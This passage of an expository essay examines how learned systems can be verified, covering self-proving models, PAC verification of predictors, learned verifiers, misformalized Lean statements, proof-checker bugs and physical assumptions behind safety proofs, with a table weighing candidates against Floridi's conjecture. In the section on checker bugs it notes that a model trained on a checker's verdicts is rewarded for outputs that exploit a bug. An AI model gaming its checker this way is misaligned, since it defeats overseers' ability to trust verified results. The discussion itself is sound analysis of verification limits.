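The last model is wrong on 1.4% of inputs. A user who accepts only proved answers gets an answer on 96% of inputs and never gets a wrong one. That user misses the correct answers on the other 2.6% of inputs, where the model is right but fails to prove it.

A few lines of code can compute greatest common divisors perfectly, so the experiment demonstrates a training method rather than a broad system. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a much wider range of problems. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that every yes/no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has one, though the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. The method also needs a separate model for each task, each with a verifier that people have written and proved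 sound. As a next step, Amit and colleagues suggest a single model that can convince many verifiers.

### Checking a predictor instead of an answer

When a task has no way to check individual answers, a buyer may still want to check the predictor as a whole. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a client who pays a company to train a predictor. The client wants evidence that the predictor's error is close to that of the best rule in some hypothesis class. A proof that the company ran the agreed training program isn't enough, because the data may have been poor or the training may have gone badly.

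If some rule in the class is exactly right, the client can simply test the predictor on fresh examples, and the number needed doesn't depend on the VC dimension. When labels are noisy, a test is not enough. A mushroom guide with an error of 14% could be nearly the best possible or far from it. The company can help by proving that no rule does much better. For the cap-width rules, "edible exactly when the cap is narrower than t", such a proof could go like this:

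1. The company claims that 7% of the mushrooms in the wood are inedible with caps narrower than 5 cm, and another 7% are edible with caps wider than 6 cm.
2. If t is 5 cm or more, the rule is wrong about the whole first group. If t is less than 5 cm, it is wrong about the whole second group. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 7%.
3. The client checks both percentages on a random sample. If they hold, the guide's error is at most about twice the best possible.

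Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules that join d thresholds together. Finding a rule that comes within a factor of two of the best takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but the client can check one with about √d. For 10,000 thresholds, checking takes about a hundred times fewer examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that checking takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues found other classes where it takes almost as many examples as learning.

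A dishonest company has only a small probability of fooling the client. But the client learns only the average error on one distribution, so a guide that mislabels a single rare and deadly kind would still pass.

### What can't a checker check?

The main limit of these methods is that many tasks have no specification that a program could check. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a mushroom is edible, an essay is good or a diagnosis is right. Even in mathematics, a proof in ordinary language needs a human reader. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at ten research problems and says that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review.

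A system could accept such questions as input and decline to answer any of them, like the system with a database and a calculator that Kalai and colleagues described, but its coverage of what people ask would then be low. Developers could also train a second model as the checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers and notes that self-proving models and PAC verification rely on hand-crafted ones. A learned verifier is a predictor that makes errors, and repeated attempts make it more likely that a false result gets through. If it accepts one bad proof in 1,000, at least one of 300 independent attempts to prove a false statement will succeed about 26% of the time. Extra attempts, which raised coverage without adding false results when Lean's kernel checked the proofs, would add them with a learned verifier.

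Another difficulty is that a formal statement may not mean what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, which is still open, states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Someone might write it as "for every N, there are primes p < q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4". This is equivalent to the conjecture in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If p and q are natural numbers, then p − q is 0, the last condition always holds, and the statement follows from the infinitude of primes. Lean's kernel would rightly accept a short proof, and a careless reader might announce that an AI had proved the twin prime conjecture.

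People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. For a research result, the statement may take a few lines and the proof thousands. The remaining risk is in the statement and definitions, where experts can look for errors. A vague request in ordinary language still has no precise statement to read.

Checkers can also have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. Such bugs rarely matter to people writing honest proofs, but a model trained on the checker's verdicts is rewarded for any output the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug. Using one checker to verify another doesn't fully solve this. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) warns that a program that verifies itself could contain an error that makes it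 wrongly certify its own correctness. Gödel's work also implies that Lean's logic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The usual theory fits even less well when the checker is a person, because it models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

These objections show that the guarantee is conditional, but covering a wider range of questions doesn't add conditions. The same kernel checks a proof about prime numbers and a proof about fluid flow. The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and because a formal proof is a file, anyone can run it through a second checker written by someone else. The two checkers might share a mistake, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about separately written programs, but a false proof would go undetected only if both accepted it.

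Proofs about the physical world also depend on assumptions that no proof checker can confirm. Floridi cites Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) for the point that safety guarantees are often achievable only in simplified simulations. Floridi's own example of a component that offers certainty is a braking controller that engineers have verified under defined conditions. Engineers might prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops within 30 metres, on the assumption that the coefficient of friction between tyre and road is at least 0.7. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the same car needs about 200 metres, because the assumption is false even though the proof is still valid.

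This seriously limits what proofs can do for safety, but it is not a trade-off with scope, because it affects even a controller for a single car on a single road. A broader system probably depends on more assumptions about the world, so more of them could fail. Engineers can reduce the risk by measuring friction while the car is moving and slowing down when it is too low, but they then have to rely on the sensor.

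### Which claims do the candidates refute?

| Candidate | Claim that it refutes | Why it doesn't refute more |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert and seL4 | No useful program can be proved correct on an unlimited range of inputs | People wrote them by hand, for structured inputs |
| A language model with a high score | No learned system can answer most questions correctly on a varied and difficult test | The score guarantees nothing about any single answer |
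| AlphaProof, or any model whose proofs must pass Lean's kernel | No system with a learned part can cover a broad domain without ever giving a false answer | It abstains often, and the domain needs formal statements |
| Amit and colleagues' divisor model | A learned model can't give a guarantee for each individual answer | The task is narrow |
| A predictor that passes PAC verification | Checking a predictor always takes as much data as learning one | The guarantee is an average over one distribution |

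The third row is the most important for Floridi's conjecture. Mathematics is a broad domain by most standards, the specification doesn't depend on the model, and soundness holds for every input. Floridi could reply that such a system has no certainty because it often fails to give the correct output, and his definition does count "don't know" as an error when the specification demands an answer. He could also call it one of the hybrids he recommends, in which a verified core sits inside a learned system with wide scope. But the guarantee here covers every answer the whole system gives, not only the core's behaviour.

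The small family-relations components in *Attention at Absolute Zero* are a counterexample to the stronger claim that no learned system can be right on every input without abstaining, because their correctness proofs cover an unlimited set of inputs. However, their task is much narrower than mathematics, and a simple program could do it.

Nobody has yet presented a learned system that handles open-ended requests in ordinary language, rarely abstains and is provably right on every input. Proving that such a system makes no mistakes would require an independent specification of the correct response to every request, and none exists. People can still support the claim that such systems always err by pointing to an obvious mistake, which they can recognize without a full specification.
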